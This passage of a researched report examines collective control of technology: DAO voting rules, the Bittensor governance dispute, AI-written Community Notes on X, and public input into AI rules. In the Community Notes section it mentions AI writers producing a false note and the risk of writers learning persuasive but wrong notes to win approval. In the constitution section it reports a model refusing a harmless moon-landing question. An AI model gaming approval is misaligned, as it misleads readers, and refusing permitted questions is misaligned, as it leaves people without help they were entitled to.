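- Most of the DAOs require holders to register before voting, partly to stop the organisation's own tokens from voting. On average only 21 per cent of the eligible tokens were registered. Many of the rest sit on exchanges, where the customers who own them usually can't vote.
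- Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy votes, raid the treasury and sell. None of these DAOs has suffered such an attack. But Curve, a trading platform, gives full voting power only to people who lock their tokens for four years. Many prefer to let a company called Convex do the locking, and Convex now has 53 per cent of Curve's votes.
- Delegation lets busy people take part through somebody better informed, but most DAOs make each holder choose a single delegate. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegated voters had 19.5 percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. In about 40 per cent of the DAOs with delegation, the difference was negligible.

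Both studies count accounts, and one person can have several, so the true concentration may be higher. However, *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes to decide alone in only 7.54 per cent of them.

Madhwal and colleagues found that tokens of DAOs with more concentrated voting power had not earned detectably lower returns, although their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. They therefore found little sign that investors who dislike how a few people run a DAO discipline those people by selling tokens.

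### The same vote under three rules

Token voting gives more power to richer members. An alternative called quadratic voting makes each extra vote cost more than the last, so that *n* votes cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Suppose 66 members of a DAO are deciding what to do with spare computing time. One investor with 10,000 tokens wants to rent it out, 20 researchers with 100 tokens each want to train a model, and 45 hobbyists with 4 tokens each want free access. If each token is worth one credit and everyone uses all their credits on this question, each voting rule produces a different winner.

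| Option | One token, one vote | One person, one vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent it out (1 investor) | **10,000** | 1 | 100 |
| Train a model (20 researchers) | 2,000 | 20 | **200** |
| Free access (45 hobbyists) | 180 | **45** | 90 |

The investor can change two of these results by opening 100 accounts with 100 tokens in each. If the DAO counts accounts as people, the investor has 100 votes and beats the hobbyists. Under quadratic voting, each account gets ten votes, so the investor has 1,000 and beats the researchers. Splitting the tokens gains nothing under one token, one vote, which helps explain why most DAOs accept that rule even though it favours the rich.

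The other two rules therefore need proof that each voter is a distinct person. Debian can give each developer one vote because its delegates decide who joins. A DAO that anyone can join under a false name has no such check, and adding one deters people. Goldfinch, a lending project, requires voters to prove their identity, and Pahari and colleagues found that holders had registered only 0.43 per cent of its tokens. According to Allen and colleagues, the existing methods of stopping one person from posing as many voters are imperfect. Even a perfect method wouldn't stop the investor from paying real people for their votes.

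### Covenant AI's accusations

Bittensor pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work such as answering prompts or training models. It consists of subnets, separate marketplaces that each have an owner, a task and a token. The network regularly creates new TAO and divides it among the subnets, and trading in a subnet's token affects how much that subnet gets. Covenant AI had three subnets.

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare wrote that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves "deploys changes unilaterally whenever he chooses, without process and without consensus". Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its chat channels, retiring its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell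 from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, using the network's word for payments of new tokens. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running, and the sales affected the subnets' payments just as anybody else's would. He put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism of Covenant. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the network.

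The two accounts of the payments differ less than they seem to, because a large investor can reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, without any special access. The ledger records trades and payments, so an outsider could work out how much of any fall in income came from Steeves's sales.

Steeves had already conceded part of Dare's case about control. TAO Daily, a news site that covers the network, reports in *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* that he stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, about a year after a major upgrade in February 2025. When he stepped down, he acknowledged that the network wasn't fully decentralised and promised a voting system before the end of 2026.

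Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a more specific charge from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day Covenant left. The website alleged that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders signed within minutes. The ledger shows when each key signed, but not who controlled a machine or whether somebody who signed quickly had already read the code.

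### Who can change Bittensor's rules

As of mid-2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Triumvirate, three people with Opentensor Foundation keys, controls privileged operations such as software upgrades. Two of the three must approve an upgrade, according to *Release process*. Other powers are shared more widely.

| Power | Who has it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network's software | Any two members of the Triumvirate | The exact code, and which keys approved it |
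| Dividing new TAO among subnets | Buyers and sellers of subnet tokens, under formulas in the software | Trades and payments |
| Setting a subnet's task and how to score the work | The subnet's owner | Whatever the owner publishes |
| Moderating the chat channels | Whoever runs the chat server | Very little |

Steeves's denial is consistent with these rules, since no key holder can stop the payments alone. But any two could approve new software with different formulas. Even if all three keys belonged to different people, control would not count as decentralised, because a single organisation appointed the key holders.

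Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, counted 121,567 accounts that took part in the network between March 2023 and February 2025. Sharing the work gave these participants no say over the software, which could be replaced for everyone with two signatures. Owners do have a say when each must install updates on their own machine. Bitcoin and Ethereum work this way, and both have split after disagreements, with each side running its own version.

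### What has changed since Covenant left

Outsiders can now check upgrades more thoroughly. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)*, the notes for a July 2026 upgrade, explains how to build the software from its source code and compare it byte for byte with the version awaiting signatures. This would expose a hidden change, but outsiders who objected to a disclosed change would still have no vote on it.

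The same upgrade changed who can own a subnet. On the evening Covenant left, Steeves had announced that ownership would depend on how long people committed their tokens, to give investors a warning before an owner pulled out. A rival who locks up enough tokens can now take over a subnet, and Bittensor's *Releases* gives the threshold since August as 18 per cent. Steeves announced the rule within hours of Covenant's departure and it was adopted three months later, which suggests he has a lot of influence, but not that he could have imposed it alone.

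Token holders have less formal power over upgrades than they had under earlier rules. Under Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), proposals needed a majority in a Senate of the largest delegates. Developers have since removed the Senate's voting function, and by mid-2026 there was no voting on the blockchain.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement in which up to 20 appointed people could submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. A panel of up to 32 could then cancel it if 51 per cent voted against. Otherwise it would take effect after one or two days, even if nobody on the panel had voted. That is very little time to read a software change and organise opposition to it.

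In May, Steeves promised the new system for the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. As of November 2026, the list of upgrades did not include it.

Half the panel's seats would go to owners of the most highly valued subnets, and half to accounts with the most tokens committed to the network. People who supply the machines would get no seats for doing so. Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, found that in the median subnet 1 per cent of accounts held 90 per cent of the committed tokens, though their data ends just before the February 2025 upgrade. They propose capping how much each account's tokens can count, but a rich holder could get round a cap by opening more accounts.

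## Community Notes: AI writes the drafts and people decide which are shown

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, counts people, unlike token voting, in which one rich holder can outweigh thousands of others. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have written notes too, but only people can rate them.

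Wikipedia's editors made the opposite choice and banned AI-written articles. X's programme is probably the largest live test of the popular idea that AI can do the work while people still make the decisions. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) list Meta, TikTok and YouTube as imitators in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, and Meta has stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Miller and his co-authors run Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company behind X. They cite a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared, so a note that arrives late does much less good.

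### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, a scoring rule that favours what people who usually disagree both approve of. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

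The algorithm adjusts its estimates of leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint until its predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint scores. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X these scores closely match political opinion, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. The leniency estimate accounts for people who like nearly everything, so their approval adds little to a note's estimated helpfulness.

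Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and the overall mean is 0.3. Eighty lean left and have a viewpoint of −1, and 20 lean right and have a viewpoint of +1. All have a leniency of 0. Everyone on the left finds Note A helpful, and nobody on the right does. Note B is rated helpful by 64 people on the left and 16 on the right, which is 80 per cent of each side. Both notes have 80 helpful ratings, but the algorithm scores them very differently.

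| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | Stays hidden |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Appears publicly |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for one on the right. The shared viewpoint accounts for most of the left's enthusiasm, leaving only 0.2 for helpfulness. A note needs about 0.4 to appear, as reported in 2025 by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. In X's data for June 2026, a note also needed about ten ratings before it could appear and about five before the algorithm rejected it.

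The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and only more ratings can overcome the pull. If the pull were as strong as five extra ratings, a note whose real ratings point to a helpfulness of 0.5 would score 0.25 after five ratings, 0.33 after ten and 0.45 after 50. This makes it hard for a few friends to publish a note, but it also holds back good notes that arrive after most people have stopped looking at the post.

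As a decision rule, bridging gives each large camp something close to a veto.

### How an AI writer earns its quota

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can apply to run an AI writer. The writer first drafts notes that raters don't see, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass an automated classifier's check for abuse. Another model predicts whether people will find the notes helpful, and enough of the notes must score well. Of 65 accounts that began this trial, 32 went on to submit notes to raters, and 19 of those are still active.

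A new AI writer can submit ten notes a day. After that, its quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes published minus the number rejected, divided by its total number of notes. The main version covers the past fortnight and excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, 15 per cent allows 200, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the writer can submit only two a day.

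The average human writer would do badly under these rules. Among human notes with enough ratings, 10.4 per cent are published and 9.0 per cent are rejected. The difference gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent, which would normally limit an AI writer to the minimum allowance of five notes a day.

AI writers can also choose only from lists of posts that X gives them, which it calls feeds. The lists are based on how many users have asked for a note or shown doubt in another way, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Successful writers get access to longer lists, where posts appear sooner but fewer of them need a note.

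| Feed | Posts a day | Typical age of a post | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | Every AI writer |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | Writers with 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5 per cent and at most 10 per cent rejected |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | The same writers |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | Those who also have 100 more notes published than rejected in the past 90 days |

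The quotas protect raters from floods of poor notes, a kind of protection that Wikipedia's editors and curl's developers lacked. But the quotas also discourage AI writers from writing about divisive subjects. Suppose an AI writer submits 100 notes about scams and has a hit rate of 20 per cent, which allows it 500 notes a day. If it then submits 100 accurate notes about an election rumour, and raters split along party lines on all of them, its hit rate falls to 10 per cent and its quota to 50 notes a day.

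### What raters think of AI notes

Raters seem to prefer AI notes to human ones, though how strongly depends on the comparison. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, covers the 423,915 notes that people and AI wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X published 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Raters gave 304 ratings for each AI note published and 908 for each human note published.

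These figures make AI writers look somewhat better than they are. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that few people will see. R Street also counts some automated notes as human. Indicator found that the most active contributor had ties to Web3 Antivirus, a security company that automatically posts warnings about cryptocurrency scams.

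Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a fairer comparison. They built an AI writer that used Grok to find evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write. It submitted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result.

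Timing probably explains much of this. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note, and the median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

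Both studies found that AI writers sometimes wrote notes for posts that didn't need them. Raters who disliked an AI note were more likely to give this reason than raters who disliked a human note. AI writers corrected jokes and took figures of speech literally. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an independent project that wrote the first AI note to appear publicly. According to R Street, the project's first version produced too many poor notes, and a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved it.

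X's own study covers 2 to 29 June 2026 and a program called the Community Writer. The program wrote 41 per cent of the notes that raters received and 52 per cent of those that appeared publicly, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. All other writers combined needed nearly four times as many ratings for each published note. The program saves some ratings by deleting notes early. It checks ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts it will fail.

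These studies all measure approval rather than checking whether the notes were true. An AI writer that learns to win approval could also learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a leading AI writer produced a false note about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, though raters stopped other AI errors.

### Who runs the AI writers

Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that the public saw in the first three weeks of May 2026. It assumed that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. R Street made a similar assumption a month later, describing the most productive AI writers as small-scale operators, often individuals. It used this description to argue against state laws that would burden such people, although it said elsewhere in the same study that it could not identify who ran the accounts.

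X itself ran most of them. Its engineers disclosed this around the start of October in the paper on the Community Writer, and also released the program's code. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, written with Indicator's editors, then counted the notes from the program's six accounts. In September those accounts wrote more than 90 per cent of all AI notes and 55 per cent of all notes that appeared publicly. X discloses more than its competitors by publishing its ratings and scoring algorithm, but for months outsiders could not learn from either who was writing the notes.

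According to Miller and colleagues, X's position is that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other AI writer. It went through the same trial, has the same quotas, uses only the public interface and runs separately from X's internal systems. The algorithm scores its notes like anyone else's.

DiResta, who studies online rumours, accepts that the notes might succeed because they are good, but points out that X has advantages even when the same rules apply to everyone. About 9 per cent of the six accounts' notes become public, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some prolific people. X stands out for the number of notes it writes, with the Community Writer drafting about 240,000 in June. Few volunteers could afford to do that, because outsiders have to pay to use Grok or to search X's posts, which are often the best evidence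 about other posts. X's engineers can do both for free.

The quotas apply per account, not per operator. The Community Writer submitted roughly 1,400 notes a day in June, nearly three times the maximum for one account. Outsiders can run several accounts too, as Li and Bakker did, but each account has to earn its own quota. X also trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write better notes. X's terms forbid using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, which would seem to stop a competitor from doing the same.

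DiResta, who runs an independent AI writer, explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where her program can't necessarily read the answers without paying. It has to wait until a journalist repeats what an official has already said in public.

### What raters control and what X controls

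Raters still have a veto, because the Community Writer's notes need their approval like anyone else's, and most never get it. Raters know that they are making a decision, and the rating form identifies AI notes in purple text. They also meet the standard of meaningful involvement in that they can change the outcome and have time to judge at least simple claims, since nobody makes them rate notes quickly. Some may still suffer from automation bias and approve a confident note without opening its sources.

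In June, however, software discarded about five out of six of the Community Writer's drafts before any person saw them. Of roughly 240,000 drafts, about 40,000 were submitted as notes, and about 3,600 of those appeared publicly. Raters could choose among the submitted notes, but they couldn't recover a good draft that the software had discarded.

| Decision | Who makes it for a Community Writer note | What people outside X can do |
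|---|---|---|
| Which posts to check | X's model, working from posts that users flag | Request a note, or write one |
| What the note says and cites | Two versions of Grok | Suggest sources, or write a competing note |
| Whether to withdraw it early | X's model, working from the first few ratings | Rate it quickly |
| Whether it appears publicly | Raters, through the bridging algorithm | Rate it |
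| The threshold, quotas and feeds | X | Inspect the code and complain |

The choice of posts may matter most. X's model keeps only 17 per cent of posts in the XXL feed, those where it expects a note to succeed, and drops about a quarter of those on which a human note did succeed. People can fill these gaps, and 30 per cent of the posts with a published note had no AI note.

A writer could still introduce bias by correcting one party's false claims twice as often as the other's. Every note could be accurate, neutral and popular with both sides, so the bridging algorithm would approve them all, but readers would get a slanted picture of who lies. R Street warned that a few prolific AI operators could introduce such a bias. There is no evidence that X's program does this, and outsiders could check the public data for it. The risk is greater when the company that owns the network also owns the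 AI writer, particularly at X, because Elon Musk, who controls it, often takes sides in the disputes.

Speed gives X more influence too. When a post had notes from both the Community Writer and somebody else, the Community Writer's note came first 60 per cent of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. An early note has longer to collect ratings, and people who might have written their own may decide not to bother. Miller and colleagues found that 42 per cent of posts with a published note had no human note, and they think human contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. That is plausible for some posts, but perhaps nobody would have written a note on the others anyway.

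X is also testing collaborative notes, which give people more say over the wording. According to R Street, an AI system writes a draft when a top contributor asks for one, and contributors then improve it with ratings and suggestions before it can appear. In the ordinary system, a rater who likes everything except one sentence can't change that sentence.

X can change any of these rules on its own, so control of Community Notes isn't decentralised, even though thousands of people take part in its decisions each day. Because the algorithm and the ratings are public, outsiders can recalculate the scores, as Li and Bakker did, and would probably notice if X secretly promoted a note. But they can't vote against a new threshold. They could copy the system, but the copy's notes wouldn't appear under misleading posts on X.

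### Why most notes never appear

In October 2026, 88 per cent of all notes carried the label "Needs More Ratings", a share that DiResta and her co-authors say has been fairly stable for three years. Some of these notes have too few ratings. Others have dozens, but their support comes mainly from one political side, and the algorithm leaves them undecided in case raters from the other side later support them.

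Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of notes with this label had fewer than ten ratings in June. If that was still true in October, more raters would help the roughly 48 per cent of all notes that had fewer than ten ratings, but not the further 40 per cent that had at least ten and hadn't won enough agreement.

People supplied about 34 million ratings in the seven months R Street studied, an average of roughly 80 per note, but these were very unevenly spread because raters mostly see notes on popular posts. R Street estimates that if raters reviewed the 7,040 AI notes that were short of ratings, X would publish about 6,200 of them. The estimate assumes these notes are as good as the ones raters had already judged, and many are probably on posts that few people would read anyway.

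Disagreement is harder to fix. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examines a rumour that spread after the city's primary on 2 June 2026. Posts on X alleged that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. In fact, the Associated Press's automatic feed had added the votes for one group of candidates and then, a minute later, those for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

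People and AI systems wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim, and 51 of the notes correctly debunked it. The posts had about 25 million views, and Musk boosted accounts that made the claim. A federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration checked the official records and said the claim was false. None of the 60 notes appeared on the posts, even though nearly all of the accurate ones had plenty of ratings.

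The thirteen notes written entirely by AI did no better than the others. One of X's collaborative notes supported the rumour at first, because the AI system had confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but had not checked whether the missing votes arrived a minute later.

The worked example shows what probably happened. If one side approves of a note and the other rejects it, the algorithm attributes the difference to viewpoint and gives the note little credit for helpfulness. It can't distinguish a note rejected for being slanted from one rejected for being true but unwelcome. DiResta concludes that on such claims one party can veto a basic fact. A lower threshold would let more true notes through, but each side could also publish notes that the other considers propaganda, and Community Notes would lose the cross-party approval that makes people trust it.

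Bridging sometimes works on divisive subjects. In R Street's data, X published 15.8 per cent of AI notes on political topics and 5.7 per cent of human ones. Notes do best against scams, fake images and miracle cures, which no party has a reason to defend. DiResta supports the programme as an addition to professional fact-checking but objects to companies using it as a replacement.

### Are human writers leaving?

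People had started to leave before the first AI writer began work in September 2025. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, and Indicator reports that the number mostly fell during 2025. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63 per cent were still active six months later, compared with 44 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

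*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the study behind these figures, suggests that part of the reason is disappointment. It compares people whose first note scored just above 0.4, and so appeared publicly, with people whose first note scored just below. The notes were presumably about equally good, but people whose first note appeared were 5 per cent more likely to write another. The effect is small, but the share of notes that appeared fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025, so a growing number of writers never got that encouragement.

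AI doesn't seem to have caused a collapse since then. R Street found that human accounts wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, with no clear decline. X's figures for June imply that writers other than the Community Writer submitted nearly 60,000 notes in four weeks, and most of those writers were people. Both figures count notes, not writers, so fewer people could be writing more notes each. The Community Writer has also grown so quickly that its effect on people may not be visible yet.

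AI could still drive out human writers by making it harder for their notes to get attention. Every note competes for the same raters, and the Community Writer often reaches them first. But Miller and colleagues suggest that rating is more satisfying when it helps make a note public. Of the ratings given to Community Writer notes, 29 per cent went to notes that became public, compared with 17 per cent for notes by top writers. The researchers don't test whether this keeps raters in the programme.

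Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers, because the rules let AI write notes but not rate them. R Street proposes letting several AI raters, trained to represent different political views, give early ratings that carry less weight than human ones. That would shorten the queue, but AI raters trained on past ratings would tend to approve what people approved before, and AI writers already train on those ratings. The Community Writer has taken a small step in this direction, since its software can withdraw a note after three people have rated it, before other raters get to decide.

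## Asking the public how an AI system should behave

Community Notes raters decide which notes appear, but X alone writes the rules they work under. Some AI companies and governments have asked the public what the rules for AI should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, then trained a model on their answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public.

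### From a survey to a trained model

Anthropic was already using a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution. The model drafts two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. To bring in the public, the researchers mainly had to replace the list. They went through six steps:

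1. **Choose participants.** A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. **Gather statements.** Participants could propose rules on Polis, an online discussion tool, once they had voted on at least 30 proposals by others. They submitted 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275.
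3. **Vote.** Participants could agree, disagree or pass. They cast 38,252 votes, but they didn't discuss the statements with one another.
4. **Find agreement.** Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other (0.72) would just have missed it.
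5. **Write the rules.** The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. **Test the model.** They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

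The comparison shows that a different list produced a different model, but not that the public was needed to write the list. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by stressing impartiality themselves. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow a particular principle.

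Participants voted on each statement separately, so they never said which should take priority when two conflicted. The model had to resolve those conflicts itself. Anthropic later added one principle from the trial, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### How the votes are combined

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the 2023 process involves a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly right, because Huang and colleagues multiplied the groups' levels of support together to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

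Suppose 100 people are choosing how a chatbot should answer a woman whose parents disapprove of her fiancé. The chatbot could encourage her to follow her own wishes, or help her weigh them against her family's. People may approve of both answers.

| Group | Approve "follow her own wishes" | Approve "weigh both" |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (60 people) | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| Middle (25 people) | 20 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
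| Smallest (15 people) | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) |
| Total approvals | **77** | 74 |
| The three shares multiplied | 0.14 | **0.45** |

The chatbot will tell her to follow her own wishes if the developer counts approvals, but will help her weigh both if the developer multiplies the groups' support. The second rule protects the 15 people in the smallest group, but also lets them block something that 74 of the other 85 want. Community Notes' bridging algorithm has the same drawback.

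The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it merged the smallest group into the largest, 57 of the 75 people in the combined group would approve of the first answer and 54 of the second. The products would be 0.61 and 0.58, so the first answer would win instead. The 2023 trial had only two groups, so a small community with unusual views on a few subjects could easily have been absorbed into one of them.

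A third approach is to share out the decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes proportionality, which means that a group making up 15 per cent of the people should be able to influence at least 15 per cent of the decisions. If the 100 people were choosing 20 rules, the groups would get 12, five and three. The smallest group could then protect what it cared about most without a veto over everything else, although the resulting rules might not fit together well. Bachmann and colleagues, who study voting theory, criticise the 2023 trial for offering no formal guarantee of proportionality.

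### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not vote on general principles. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

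People agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. The figure probably overstates agreement with the Model Spec somewhat, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

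Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, January 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated in the same survey, along with a condensed version containing at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list includes a request for balanced arguments and another for a clear, one-sided answer. The condensed version keeps only the request for balance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

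They then tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual participant preferred the same answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's, and a model trained to satisfy them could still disappoint many people.

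OpenAI is still pursuing the idea. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, it says it is investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of AI. In later research on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that choosing AI's values "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam adverts

Unlike a survey, a citizens' assembly gives people time to hear arguments before they give their opinions. On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon online discussing how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. They chose participants by age, gender and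 region, and gave them a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants then discussed the proposals in 44 groups and put questions to experts.

Participants answered the same questions before and after taking part. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent, so an ordinary poll would have greatly overstated support among people who had considered the issue. Support for most other rules fell by less than ten points. The ministry had no comparison group, so it can't tell how much of the change came from the discussion rather than the handbook or the experts.

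Afterwards, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the problem, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should. At least 71 per cent must have agreed with both, so the result gives legislators little help in choosing between them.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has called the participants "statistically the same as the wider polity", which was roughly true of their age and gender. But 93 per cent of them needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with an estimated 54 per cent of Taiwan's workforce, and 88 per cent had at least a college degree. People who reply to a text message about AI are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't.

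Tang says the organisers called the assembly to deal with scam adverts, many of which used deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos) of famous people. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, a website about Tang's work, credits it with three measures, which it says 85 per cent of participants supported:

- labelling unsigned adverts as probable scams
- making platforms liable for losses from deepfake adverts that nobody asked for
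- slowing down services that don't comply

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, enacted in July 2024, contains similar measures. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms must check who places and pays for adverts, and make sure adverts disclose deepfakes of people. Platforms must also remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it. A platform that fails to act may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser, and in serious cases the government can restrict its traffic.

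It is harder to say how much the assembly contributed. The ministry's account records no vote on the three measures, though 85.5 per cent of participants supported substantial fines for platforms that misuse AI. The ministry says only that the results "correspond" to the draft law. According to the Ministry of Justice, the government had been issuing anti-fraud strategies since July 2022, and the cabinet approved the draft on 9 May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly. The participants may have shaped the law, or may have given public backing to measures officials already wanted.

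The law itself binds companies. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the government fined Meta NT$16 million (about $533,000) in 2025 for breaking it. Meta told the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) that it had removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. This count starts before the law took effect and leaves out the scams Meta missed, so it can't show whether the law worked.

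### Can an AI mediator help people agree?

The best-known test of an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting method similar to Debian's to combine the predicted rankings. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

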